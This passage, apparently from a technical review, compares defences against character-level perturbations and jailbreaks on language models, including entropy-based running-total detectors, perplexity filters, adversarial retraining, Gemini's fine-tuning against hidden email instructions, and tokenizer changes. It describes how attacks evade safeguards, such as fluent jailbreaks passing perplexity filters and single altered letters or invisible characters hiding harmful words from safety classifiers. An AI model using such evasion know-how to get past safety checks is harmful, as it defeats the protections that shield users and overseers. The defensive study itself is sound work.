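The method first calculates the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median as the normal level. It estimates the normal spread from how far the values typically lie from that median. For each token of the user's message, it then subtracts the normal level from the entropy and divides by the spread, which gives a standardised value Z. Finally, it keeps a running total W:

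W(new) = the larger of 0 and W(old) + Z

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In an invented example, the normal level is 2 nats, the spread is 1 nat and the threshold is 4.5.

| Token | Entropy | Z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.0, alarm |

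Four moderately high values in a row trigger the alarm, although no single value is extreme. The total was last zero at token 3, so the detector estimates that the change began at token 4.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on 1,012 prompts with attack strings from five families of search program, several of which try to produce fluent text. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a varied set of instructions, chosen to have about the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks. A threshold on whole-prompt perplexity could therefore do no better than chance.

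The table gives F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that were attacks. Since half the prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67.

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
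| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The entropy method was clearly better on three models and slightly better or equal on the others. The best window length was 1 token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for one, so a window that suits one scoring model may not suit another.

Most of the improvement came from the running total. On Llama 2 7B, replacing one-token windows with a running total raised the score from 0.73 to 0.87 for surprise and from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues preferred entropy, although it scored lower, because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. A service that already has a perplexity detector could try accumulating its token scores before adopting a different measure.

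The researchers also replaced the harmless prompts with ones of higher perplexity, to imitate technical or multilingual traffic. When the target perplexity was three times as high, the windowed detectors' average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the entropy method's rose from 0.81 to 0.82. However, they chose new thresholds for each set of harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show how a detector with a fixed threshold would perform if its traffic changed.

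The advantage also disappeared on held-out attacks. When the threshold was set using the other attack families, the entropy method averaged between 0.45 and 0.49 on the remaining family, and the best windowed detector averaged between 0.47 and 0.51. These scores are low partly because each test contained far more harmless prompts than attacks, but both methods were tested on the same prompts. A more sensitive setting gave the entropy method a small lead again.

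The running total is designed to ignore brief jumps, so it is poorly suited to detecting an isolated typo. Entropy is also a weaker signal than surprise because it reflects only how the damaged token affects uncertainty about later tokens, not how improbable the token itself is. Typos throughout a message might raise the total steadily, especially if the detector accumulates surprise instead of entropy. But if an attacker begins the message with typos, or a user types badly throughout, there is no change partway through to detect.

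### Attacks written in fluent language

In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested perplexity filtering on 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public websites and forums. Such prompts use role-play, invented scenarios and similar devices to try to get around a model's safety training. Testing six open models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The detector did not flag the prompt in any of these records, and the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them.

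The result is less precise than it looks, because all 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts. If the detector catches none of 100 independently chosen prompts, its true detection rate could still be as high as 3%. Even that would be too low to be useful, and the result agrees with Google's finding on attacks in ordinary language.

Pratap and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their further claim that no other threshold would work without rejecting most harmless traffic. The detector flagged nothing even at the lowest threshold they tested, and they didn't measure how often a lower one would flag harmless prompts. Google's test, which set its threshold on harmless data, is better evidence that the detector fails because of the attacks themselves and not only because of the threshold.

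A fluent jailbreak can be combined with a character-level perturbation. If a harmful request in ordinary language has one altered letter in the word that a safety classifier relies on, most of the request's tokens are as probable as those in harmless text, and only the altered word gives the detector evidence of the perturbation.

### How much typos raise the score

Jain, Shi, Alshaalan, Pratap and their colleagues all tested detection on attacks other than typos or look-alike characters, so their detection rates don't apply directly to character-level perturbations. Direct evidence would be a detection rate for each kind of perturbation, measured at a fixed false positive rate.

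Ruan and colleagues provide part of the evidence needed, although their study was designed to compare two algorithms for training language models, Adam and Muon, rather than to detect attacks. They made four kinds of typo in the inner letters of words, at five levels of severity, and measured the perplexity of the resulting text. The figures are averages over the five levels.

| Scoring model | Letter added | Neighbouring key | Letters swapped | Letter dropped |
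|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, Adam | 41.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 38.0 |
| 124 million parameters, Muon | 39.2 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| 354 million parameters, Adam | 34.9 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| 354 million parameters, Muon | 33.1 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 30.4 |

The types of typo fall in the same order of perplexity for all four models, with added letters highest and dropped letters lowest. But the differences are small. For the first model, the gap between 41.1 and 38.0 is less than 0.1 nats per token, far too little to tell one kind of typo from another in a single prompt.

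These averages show how much typos differ from gibberish, though not how far the typos raised perplexity above that of the clean text. A threshold near 1,000, which Alon and Kamfonas found best for gibberish, would miss text with a perplexity of 41. The scoring models may differ, and some sentences will score above the average, but neither is likely to account for such a large difference.

Suppose a detector averages the surprise per token over a whole prompt, and that for harmless 300-token prompts this average follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. A false positive rate of 1% then requires a threshold of 4.16 nats. If each typo raises three tokens from 3 nats to 9, it adds 18 ÷ 300, or 0.06 nats, to the average, so a prompt that starts at the mean needs about 20 typos to be flagged.

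| Typos in the prompt | Average surprise | Share of prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.30 | 4% |
| 10 | 3.60 | 13% |
| 20 | 4.20 | 53% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the detector would miss most prompts with realistic numbers of typos. A prompt of 300 tokens has roughly 225 words, so 20 typos would put an error in about one word in eleven. Charmer, the search program that attacked Llama 2, needed fewer than three edits on average. It edited short texts, where each edit changes perplexity more, but the perplexity of harmless texts also varies more when they are short.

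Perplexity may also become a weaker signal as language models improve. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos already appear in models' training text. If so, a newer model should assign higher probabilities to common misspellings, which helps it interpret them but makes them harder to detect by perplexity. A small, older scoring model might therefore detect typos better, although it would also assign higher perplexity to code and rare languages.

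### Invisible and look-alike characters

Invisible characters can lower the perplexity of a prompt. If the same invisible character appears after every letter, the scoring model can learn the pattern from the prompt and predict it almost perfectly. Half the tokens then have a surprise near zero, which lowers the average.

Random invisible characters are harder to predict, but the score depends on how the tokenizer splits them. When a program picks each one at random from the 256 variation selectors, a model's average surprise is at least ln 256, or 5.5 nats, per character. If the tokenizer turns each character into a single token, that is well above the 3 nats of ordinary text in the example. If it splits each one into four byte tokens, the same 5.5 nats can average 1.4 per token, which is lower than the score of ordinary text. A detector could avoid this by dividing the total surprise by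 the number of visible characters instead of the number of tokens.

A single look-alike letter in an English word should be easier to detect, because it usually produces tokens that rarely occur in English. Mixed scripts in a scientific formula may also produce such tokens.

An input filter is more precise than perplexity detection for both kinds of character. Perplexity detection could add the most to a filter for misspellings in ordinary letters, but these may also raise perplexity the least.

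### Testing a detector on typos

Anyone considering a perplexity detector can run the missing test on their own traffic. They set the threshold on one sample of harmless prompts, then score a second sample with and without perturbations. For each kind and strength of perturbation, they record the detection rate and the increase in perplexity over the clean version.

Evaluations should report results separately for short and long prompts, for prose and code, and for each language. An average could hide that a detector catches typos in short English questions but flags most harmless questions in Bengali.

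Simpler alternatives are also worth testing on the same prompts. Counting the words that aren't in a dictionary detects many typos without a language model. If the service has access to the main model's internal activity, it can train a typo probe like Lee and Lee's. A perplexity detector is worth adding only if it catches perturbed prompts that these methods miss, at the same false positive rate.

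### Acting on a flag

A high perplexity score doesn't distinguish an attack from a careless message or harmless code. The more sensitive a detector is to typos, the more often it will flag prompts from people who type on small screens, write in a second language or have dyslexia, and rejecting those prompts would do more damage than most of the typos.

The flag can instead trigger spelling repair when a prompt seems to contain a misspelling. Repairing only flagged prompts would spare most clean ones the risk of a wrong correction. A windowed detector also indicates which part of the prompt caused the flag, so the corrector could leave the rest unchanged.

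Detection methods differ in how precisely they locate the attack string. On Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that about 80% of the entropy method's alarms fell entirely inside the string. For windowed perplexity, the share was 17% to 46%, depending on window length, and many of the other windows included clean text from just before the string. About one in five of the entropy method's alarms was on a harmless prompt, even though half the prompts in the test were attacks. False alarms would make up a larger share in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

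A defender can also use the score to choose which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with two versions of Llama Guard, a classifier that took about half a second per prompt. Their stream contained 16,573 harmless prompts and 724 with attack strings. Skipping the classifier for prompts with a low entropy score avoided 42% of the calls to the first version and 34% of those to the second, without lowering F1. With windowed perplexity, it avoided 18% and 14%.

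This saving is risky if the classifier also has to stop other kinds of harmful prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plain malicious requests have much the same entropy as ordinary ones, so many of them would bypass the classifier, and so would a fluent harmful request with one altered letter. It is safer to run the classifier on every prompt and add a check when the prompt's perplexity is high. For example, the system could also run the classifier on a version with corrected spelling, which may reveal a harmful word that the typo had hidden.

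## Retraining the model on perturbed text

Adversarial retraining trains a model to give the same answer to a perturbed prompt as to a clean one. It doesn't alter or reject prompts, so it suits misspellings that use ordinary letters, which filters and detectors handle badly. In published tests, it made models more tolerant of perturbations like those in the training data, usually with a small loss of accuracy on clean text. It helped less against other kinds of perturbation, and in one large experiment, further training on clean text produced most of the same improvement.

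### The worst edit and the average edit

In its strict form, adversarial retraining looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which determine f |
| x, y | A training text and its correct answer |
| x′ | A perturbed version of x |
| d(x, x′) | The edit distance between the two versions |
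| k | The edit budget, or the largest distance allowed |
| f(x′) | The model's output for the perturbed text |
| L | The loss, which is higher the worse the output is |

A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For each training text, a program searches for the permitted edit that produces the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The program must then search again, because a different edit may now be the most damaging.

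An edit within the budget can still change the meaning. With k = 1, "not" can become "now", so the program must also exclude edits that change the correct answer.

Finding the worst edit for certain is rarely practical. By the bound given earlier, a text of 100 characters can have 10,251 single edits, and the program would have to run the model on all of them for every training example. Developers therefore use a quicker search that finds a bad edit but not necessarily the worst one. Even this search can be too slow for some attacks. Jain and colleagues note that generating one gibberish string to attack a chat model can take hours on several processors, whereas strong adversarial training for image models needs fewer than ten search steps per training step.

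Data augmentation, which takes less compute, adds random perturbations to the training text. It replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random edits. Suppose that one edit in 200 lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.05, and the others have no effect. The worst loss is 3.0, but the average is only 0.07, barely above the clean text's 0.05. If the model trains on each text twice, with a new random edit each time, the chance of including the damaging edit for that text is about 1%. Most of the training covers edits that the model already handles. Random perturbations can still help if what the model learns from one typo carries over to others.

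Some developers add a further term to the loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, trained small text classifiers to minimise

loss on clean text + α × loss on perturbed text + β × difference between the two representations

The last term is the average squared difference between the vectors for each word and its perturbed form, so minimizing it trains the network to represent "excellent" and "exciellent" alike. The researchers set both α and β to 1. On every pass through the data, they made one random edit to each word (a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion). The performance of the better of their two models fell by 6.8% on average when a program edited the words with the most influence on the answer, and by 5.2% on real misspellings, which weren't in its training data. The program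 chose its edits to those words at random, so a full search of possible edits would probably have done more damage.

### Building the training set

The kinds and strengths of perturbation in the training set should be based on the measurements of the service's own model and traffic. For example, if swapped letters cause most of the drop in performance and missing spaces cause none, the training set should contain many more swapped letters than missing spaces. The strengths should range from the typical error rate in the logs to somewhat above it.

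Developers then make perturbed copies of the training prompts but leave the correct answers unchanged, because a model trained on answers with typos would learn to write typos. Numbers and program code in the prompt should stay intact too, for the same reasons as in a test set.

The training set must also keep clean rows so that the model doesn't lose accuracy on ordinary text. Keeping about half the rows clean is a reasonable first try. A safety classifier needs clean and perturbed versions of both harmful and harmless prompts. If every training prompt with mixed scripts were harmful, the classifier could learn to flag mixed scripts and reject a harmless question about a Russian name.

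The program can draw new random perturbations on each training pass, which adds variety without adding rows. The developers should also train a second copy of the model on the same rows without perturbations, for the same number of steps, to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the extra training.

The final test uses the kinds of perturbation held out earlier. The developers compare the retrained model's results with the control's on both clean and perturbed prompts.

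### Transfer between kinds of noise

In early tests of machine translation, training on one kind of noise often gave little protection against another. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained several versions of a model that represents each word as the average of its letters' vectors. This average does not depend on letter order, so the model translates scrambled words the same way as clean ones. The table gives its scores for French in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

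| Training text | Clean or scrambled test | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Real misspellings | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Both kinds of error | 31.3 | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on keyboard typos raised the score on keyboard typos by 25 points but the score on real misspellings by less than one. Training on real misspellings likewise helped almost only with real misspellings, and it lowered the clean score by seven points. Training on a mixture of the two protected against both. The tests were severe, with a typo in every word. Some of the training runs failed. With scrambled text added to the mixture, the clean score fell to 3.1. The model treats scrambled words the same as clean ones, so the added noise is unlikely to explain the drop, and the training itself was probably unstable.

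Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got better transfer with a different mixture. They left 60% of the words clean and applied each of four random character edits (deletion, insertion, substitution and swap) to 10% of the words. They then tested the model on real misspellings it had never seen, taken from Wikipedia corrections and student essays. These are the BLEU scores for German.

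| Share of words misspelt in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, training on noisy text recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point in all three languages. When 2% or 3% of the words were misspelt, which is closer to ordinary writing, the gain was 1.2 points in French and close to zero in German and Czech.

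The researchers also varied the kinds of noise in the training data and tested each model on the most heavily misspelt German text. The model trained without noise scored 12.5, and the one trained with all four kinds scored 23.3.

| Kind of noise | Trained on this kind alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Inserted letters | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substituted letters | 12.0 | 20.2 |
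| Swapped letters | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletions mattered most. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest this is because deletions and insertions, unlike substitutions and swaps, change a word's length and the distances between its letters. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise had no deletions or insertions, which may explain why it transferred so badly. Substitutions didn't help on their own but added three points when included in the mixture. The mixture may have done better partly because it altered 40% of the words, while each single kind of noise altered only 10%.

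The mixture had almost no effect on translations of Reddit posts. Writers there shorten words on purpose, such as "catho" for "catholique", and use slang and emoticons. Few of the unusual spellings are typos, and a model doesn't learn the others from random letter errors. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that training on character noise didn't help with missing words.

### Six code models in 198 versions

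Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested whether retraining works for language models that write programs. They used six models with one to seven billion parameters, two of which were CodeLlama-7B at different numerical precisions. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,087 programming tasks with solutions. Each model had one version trained on clean tasks and 32 trained on perturbed ones, for a total of 198 versions.

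The researchers perturbed only the descriptions of the tasks, in nine ways.

| Level | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Character | Typos, swapped letters, changed case |
| Word | Added synonyms, substituted synonyms, changed word forms |
| Sentence | Translation into another language and back, past tense, future tense |

They scored each model by the share of problems for which its program passed all the tests. They measured robustness by relative degradation, which is the relative accuracy drop defined earlier. For example, CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned on clean tasks, solved 35.4% of clean problems and 25.4% of perturbed ones, which gives a relative degradation of 10 ÷ 35.4, or 28%.

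Compared with fine-tuning on clean text, fine-tuning on perturbed text usually reduced relative degradation by about four to six percentage points but also reduced the share of correct solutions by one to three points.

| | Original models | Fine-tuned on clean tasks | Fine-tuned on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean problems solved | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Perturbed problems solved | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
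| Relative degradation | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from clean fine-tuning, which lowered relative degradation by 65 points. Perturbing the training data lowered it by another five, so comparing only the first and last columns would greatly overstate the effect of the perturbations. The original models may have performed poorly on the altered prompts mainly because they had little training in following written instructions.

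Relative degradation also makes the last step look more useful than it was. The perturbed training data raised the solve rate on perturbed problems by only half a percentage point and lowered it on clean problems by a full point. The ratio improved largely because the clean solve rate fell. At these rates, a service would gain overall only if more than about two-thirds of its prompts were perturbed.

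The individual models varied widely around these averages. Perturbed training raised CodeLlama-7B's score on perturbed problems from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered its clean score from 35.4% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six, fell on both, from 45.2% to 42.4% on perturbed problems and from 51.5% to 50.0% on clean ones. One model can't establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to expect stronger models to gain more.

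### Character-level results

Across the six models, relative degradation improved most consistently on tests with character perturbations. The effect size, which measures how consistently one version outperformed the other, was 0.69 for character, 0.46 for word and 0.40 for sentence perturbations.

The results are less favourable when measured by the number of problems solved. The paper breaks down the character-level results for StarCoder-1B, the smallest model. Each column in the table is a version of the model trained on different data, and each row is a test.

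| Test | Clean training | Typos | Swapped letters | Changed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Typos | 17.5% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| Swapped letters | 18.7% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Changed case | 14.8% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The version trained on clean tasks solved the most problems when the text had typos or swapped letters. Perturbed training helped only with changes of case, where all three kinds of training helped about equally. Training on swapped letters lowered relative degradation on swapped letters from 12.2% to 9.7%, but only because the model lost even more accuracy on clean problems than on perturbed ones.

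Liu and colleagues consider case changes the best of the three for training, because the model trained on them did well on all the tests. They suggest that case changes alter the surface of a text without corrupting its words. The differences are small, though, and since HumanEval has 161 problems in this study, one percentage point is fewer than two problems.

Retraining on a mixture of all nine perturbations worked better than retraining on character perturbations alone. On character-perturbed problems, StarCoder-1B solved 14.3% after clean training, 15.6% after character-level training and 16.6% after training on the mixture. The mixture lowered the score on clean problems by about one point, and character-level training lowered it by more than three. Relative degradation was nevertheless lower after character-level training (13%) than after the mixture (18%), even though the mixture gave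 higher scores on both clean and perturbed problems. Clean and robust accuracy are therefore a better basis for choosing between versions than the ratio of the two.

### The share of perturbed rows and the amount of data

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed rows from 0% to 100%, with three random samples at each intermediate level. Shares between 50% and 70% gave the best balance of robustness and clean accuracy. At 70%, CodeLlama-7B's relative degradation was about 20 points lower than with clean training, and its clean accuracy fell only slightly. Shares below 30% improved robustness less, while shares of 90% or more reduced accuracy on clean problems further. The results didn't change smoothly with the share, and CodeGen-2B hardly changed above 50%, so the best share has to be found by testing.

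This share is the percentage of rows that are perturbed, and a prompt with even one typo is a perturbed row. It isn't comparable with Karpukhin and colleagues' 40%, which is the percentage of words perturbed.

With the share fixed at 60%, doubling the training set to about 60,000 rows lowered relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models. Tripling it generally brought no further gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on a quarter or half of the original data gave clearly worse results, with clean accuracy 15% to 25% lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of doubling to a greater variety of perturbations. But more data also means more training steps, so longer training could be part of the reason.

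The experiment has limits for anyone choosing a defence today. It covers small models and mainly Python, and preliminary tests in Java and C++ showed notably worse performance. The perturbations were random, so the experiment did not test attackers who search for the most damaging edit.

### Training examples that don't match the attack

Jain and colleagues tried to train a chat model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker added a gibberish string. Generating enough of these strings for training would have taken too much computation, so they used harmful prompts written by people instead. They paired each prompt with a refusal and mixed these examples into ordinary instruction data, so that 20% of the training examples were harmful prompts.

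| Starting model | Harmful prompts in training | Answer quality | Success of plain harmful requests | Success with gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20% | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca 7B | 20% | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

Answer quality is the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference model's. The training barely affected the attack, which still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Jain and colleagues say this may be unsurprising because the model never trained on the strings that the search program makes.

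The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because plain harmful requests closely resembled the training examples and still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time. The training failed to teach the model to refuse even these, so it was a weak test of whether refusals carry over to gibberish. A harsher version, which also trained the model away from the harmful answers, made it repeat words such as "cannot" in response to most instructions. With fewer harmful prompts in the training mix, the model repeated a single token instead.

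Character-level perturbations are easier to train on directly, because a program can produce typos and look-alike letters with very little computation. Developers therefore have little reason to train on a substitute.

### Gemini's adversarial fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues report how Google retrained a much larger model, Gemini 2.5, in this way to defend it against the hidden instructions in emails and calendar entries described in the previous section.

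The developers generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and calendars. Search programs then generated hidden instructions that made the model reveal private data, and another program produced thousands of variants of them. For each successful attack, the developers obtained a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept the response only if a classifier labeled it as carrying out the user's request and ignoring the attacker's. Because the safe responses came from a model rather than people, they stayed close to the retrained model's normal style, which reduced the risk that retraining would lower its quality.

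The email tool was in the training data, while the calendar tool was held out. The table gives the success rates of new attacks, which the search programs developed separately against each model.

| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
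| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Beam Search, which produces strings of unrelated tokens, almost stopped working, even with the held-out tool. TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar.

The new model looked much more robust against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts that the programs had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only these prompts. A retrained model therefore needs testing against attacks developed for it, not only against stored ones.

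Retraining didn't visibly harm the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked with other leading models on a public leaderboard when Google released it. However, Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in much more than this training, and the report doesn't compare Gemini 2.5 with an otherwise identical model without this training. The figures therefore can't show exactly how much the training improved robustness or reduced general ability.

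None of these attacks relied on altered characters. The sharp fall for Beam Search suggests that retraining might also help against typos, since both produce improbable sequences of tokens. But a typo has to leave the word readable, and the model has to recover the intended word rather than just ignore the typo.

### When cleaning removes the training examples

Developers often clean and deduplicate training data, which can delete the perturbations the model should learn from. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, found this while training a detector of AI-written text. Their training data included RAID, a collection of human- and AI-written documents with several attacked versions of each.

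The cleaning step replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. It turned documents altered by three of the attacks back into exact copies of the originals. Deduplication then deleted the copies, so the detector's training data contained no examples of those three attacks. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35%.

The researchers trained one version of the detector on raw data and another on cleaned data, then tested each version on both raw and cleaned documents. The table shows the share of AI-written documents each version detected at a 1% false positive rate.

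| Training data | Raw documents in use | Cleaned documents in use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Cleaning the training data does harm if the detector is then used on raw documents. Detectors trained and used this way caught only 11% of the documents with look-alike letters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data instead raised these rates to 86% and 74%. Cleaning both the training data and the documents in use raised both rates to 97%, the same as for unattacked documents.

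Cleaning documents when the model is in use is therefore the stronger defence against these two attacks, and training on raw data is a useful backup in case some characters get past the filter. The two-point advantage of raw training when the documents are also cleaned is less certain, because three training runs of one configuration with different random starting points differed by almost 11 points on this measure. The version trained on cleaned data also had about 35% fewer RAID rows.

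The finding concerns a detector of AI-written English text, not a chat model. But any pipeline that restores perturbed text before training will remove the perturbed examples, whatever the model is for. Developers can avoid this by adding perturbations after cleaning, or by cleaning a separate copy of the data.

More perturbed data isn't always better. When Mady and colleagues trained on the full RAID collection, with about six times as many rows, detection rose by only half a point on RAID and fell by more than three points on another collection, MAGE.

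### Retraining only the safety classifier

Developers who can't retrain the main model, or don't want to change its answers, can retrain just the safety classifier in front of it. The classifier is usually much smaller, and they control it even when the main model belongs to another company. Retraining the classifier doesn't help users whose typos lead the main model to a wrong answer.

Retraining the classifier first may also be safer, because retraining only the main model would increase the range of perturbed text that the model can interpret but the classifier misses.

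Results for classifiers are mixed, largely because some tests were harder than others. The small classifiers from 2020 withstood random edits to important words well, but adversarial retraining gave BERT almost no protection in Pruthi and colleagues' test, where the attacker tried every permitted edit. A retrained classifier may therefore handle typos but still fail against an attacker who can make repeated attempts.

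The choice of classifier can matter more than the details of retraining. Mady and colleagues trained three language models on the same raw data and cleaned documents before classifying them. At a false positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa's detection rate was about six points higher than BERT's and 25 points higher than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had been nine points ahead of BERT on the developers' own validation data, but it was 19 points behind on the hidden test. Developers should compare several classifiers on held-out data and reset the threshold after every training run, because retraining shifts the scores.

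### Changing how text is cut into tokens

Typos do much of their damage by splitting words into unfamiliar tokens, so another approach is to make the model less dependent on the usual split. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of the merges a tokenizer normally applies, so "studying" may become "study" and "ing", or several smaller pieces. Training on such splits would show the model many ways to split the same word without changing any letters.

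Jain and colleagues suggest using BPE-dropout in training but tested it only at inference, on models trained on normal tokens. Randomly skipping 40% of the merges lowered the success rate of gibberish attacks from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Answer quality fell by about seven points on Vicuna and four on Guanaco. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%, which suggests that its refusal training depended partly on the usual tokens. Training on randomly split tokens might correct this.

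Training on correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces would probably help less with typos, because it gives the model no practice with missing or wrong letters. Large models also need this training less, since Qwen3-30B lost under three points in Zhuo and colleagues' test when it received clean text split into single characters.

Byte-level models go further and use no merges. They read text as the bytes a computer stores, one for each English letter, so substituting one English letter for another changes only one token. A Cyrillic "е" takes two bytes, and a zero-width space takes three. However, byte-level models need more tokens for the same text. "Museum" becomes six tokens instead of one or two, which slows the model and fills its context sooner.

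In Tao and colleagues' comparison, the model that read single characters kept more of its score under noise, which supports this approach. But reading characters isn't enough by itself. Belinkov and Bisk tested two German translation systems, one that read single characters and one that used byte-pair encoding. With a keyboard typo in every word, the character-based system fell from 30.0 to 3.0 BLEU points and the byte-pair system from 34.2 to 0.6. On real misspellings, the character-based system scored 12.7 and the byte-pair system 10.7. Karpukhin and colleagues' translation model also read characters, and it still needed training on noisy text to recover half of its loss in German.

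Replacing an existing model's tokenizer requires extensive retraining, because the model's weights are tied to the old vocabulary. For most services, a byte-level model is therefore worth considering when they choose a new classifier or normaliser, where the models are small and the texts are often short.

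## Testing the defences side by side and against an attacker who adapts

No published study appears to compare an input filter, adversarial retraining and a perplexity detector on the same character-level perturbations. The closest is a study by Khan and P, two researchers at Intel, who attacked one small classifier and compared a filter, retraining and a check on the consistency of the model's answers. The filter worked best against altered characters, and retraining worked best against inserted sentences. An attacker who could choose among many sentences overcame the filter almost completely.

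### One classifier and 566 items

Laya, the classifier, takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. A company could use it to label customer messages as positive, negative or neutral. It generates no text and takes at most 512 tokens of input. With 421 million parameters, it is far smaller than a modern chat model. Most of the results below are for v1, a version Khan and P trained on 2,818 synthetic examples. On unaltered items, v1 was right 87.1% of the time.

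A language model wrote the 566 items and their labels, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the collections the items came from. Real messages are longer and messier, so the exact rates may not apply to real traffic. Khan and P expect the contrast between the defences to carry over better.

The study altered every item in 81 ways. Some alterations changed only characters, while others added a sentence telling the model which option to choose, added long irrelevant text or changed the list of options. A character edit counts as successful if it turns a right answer into any wrong one, but an inserted sentence counts only if the model chooses the attacker's option. A 20% success rate is therefore harder to achieve with inserted sentences than with character edits. Both rates cover only items that the model answered correctly before the attack.

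### Keeping some attacks away from the defences

Khan and P sorted the attacks into families and let the defences use only four of them. One of the four, the character family, contained typos, capitals, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces. The held-out Unicode family contained soft hyphens, joiners, variation selectors, combining accents, full-width letters, Greek look-alikes, a control character that reverses text direction, and a message hidden in tag characters.

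They wrote the first input filter, which they call a sanitiser, using only the four permitted attack families. It removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, and deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases. Before running any held-out test, they recorded a hash of the filter's code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The hash still matched afterwards, so they hadn't adjusted this "frozen" filter to fit the results. However, because they had written all the attacks themselves, their knowledge of the held-out families could still have influenced the filter.

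They wrote a second, "informed" filter with the full list of families in mind. It applies NFKC, removes all format characters, variation selectors and accents after Latin letters, replaces Greek as well as Cyrillic look-alikes, and deletes a wider range of suspicious sentences. Its results show how well such rules can work when the designer knows what to expect.

The retraining data consisted of the 2,818 examples and 761 extra rows. The control model's extra rows were unchanged copies of existing ones, while the retrained models used the same rows with attacks from one permitted family or from all four in turn. Comparing the retrained models with the control isolates the effect of the attacks.

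### Results for character edits

Without a defence, the damage depended greatly on the edit.

| Edit | Right answers that v1 lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
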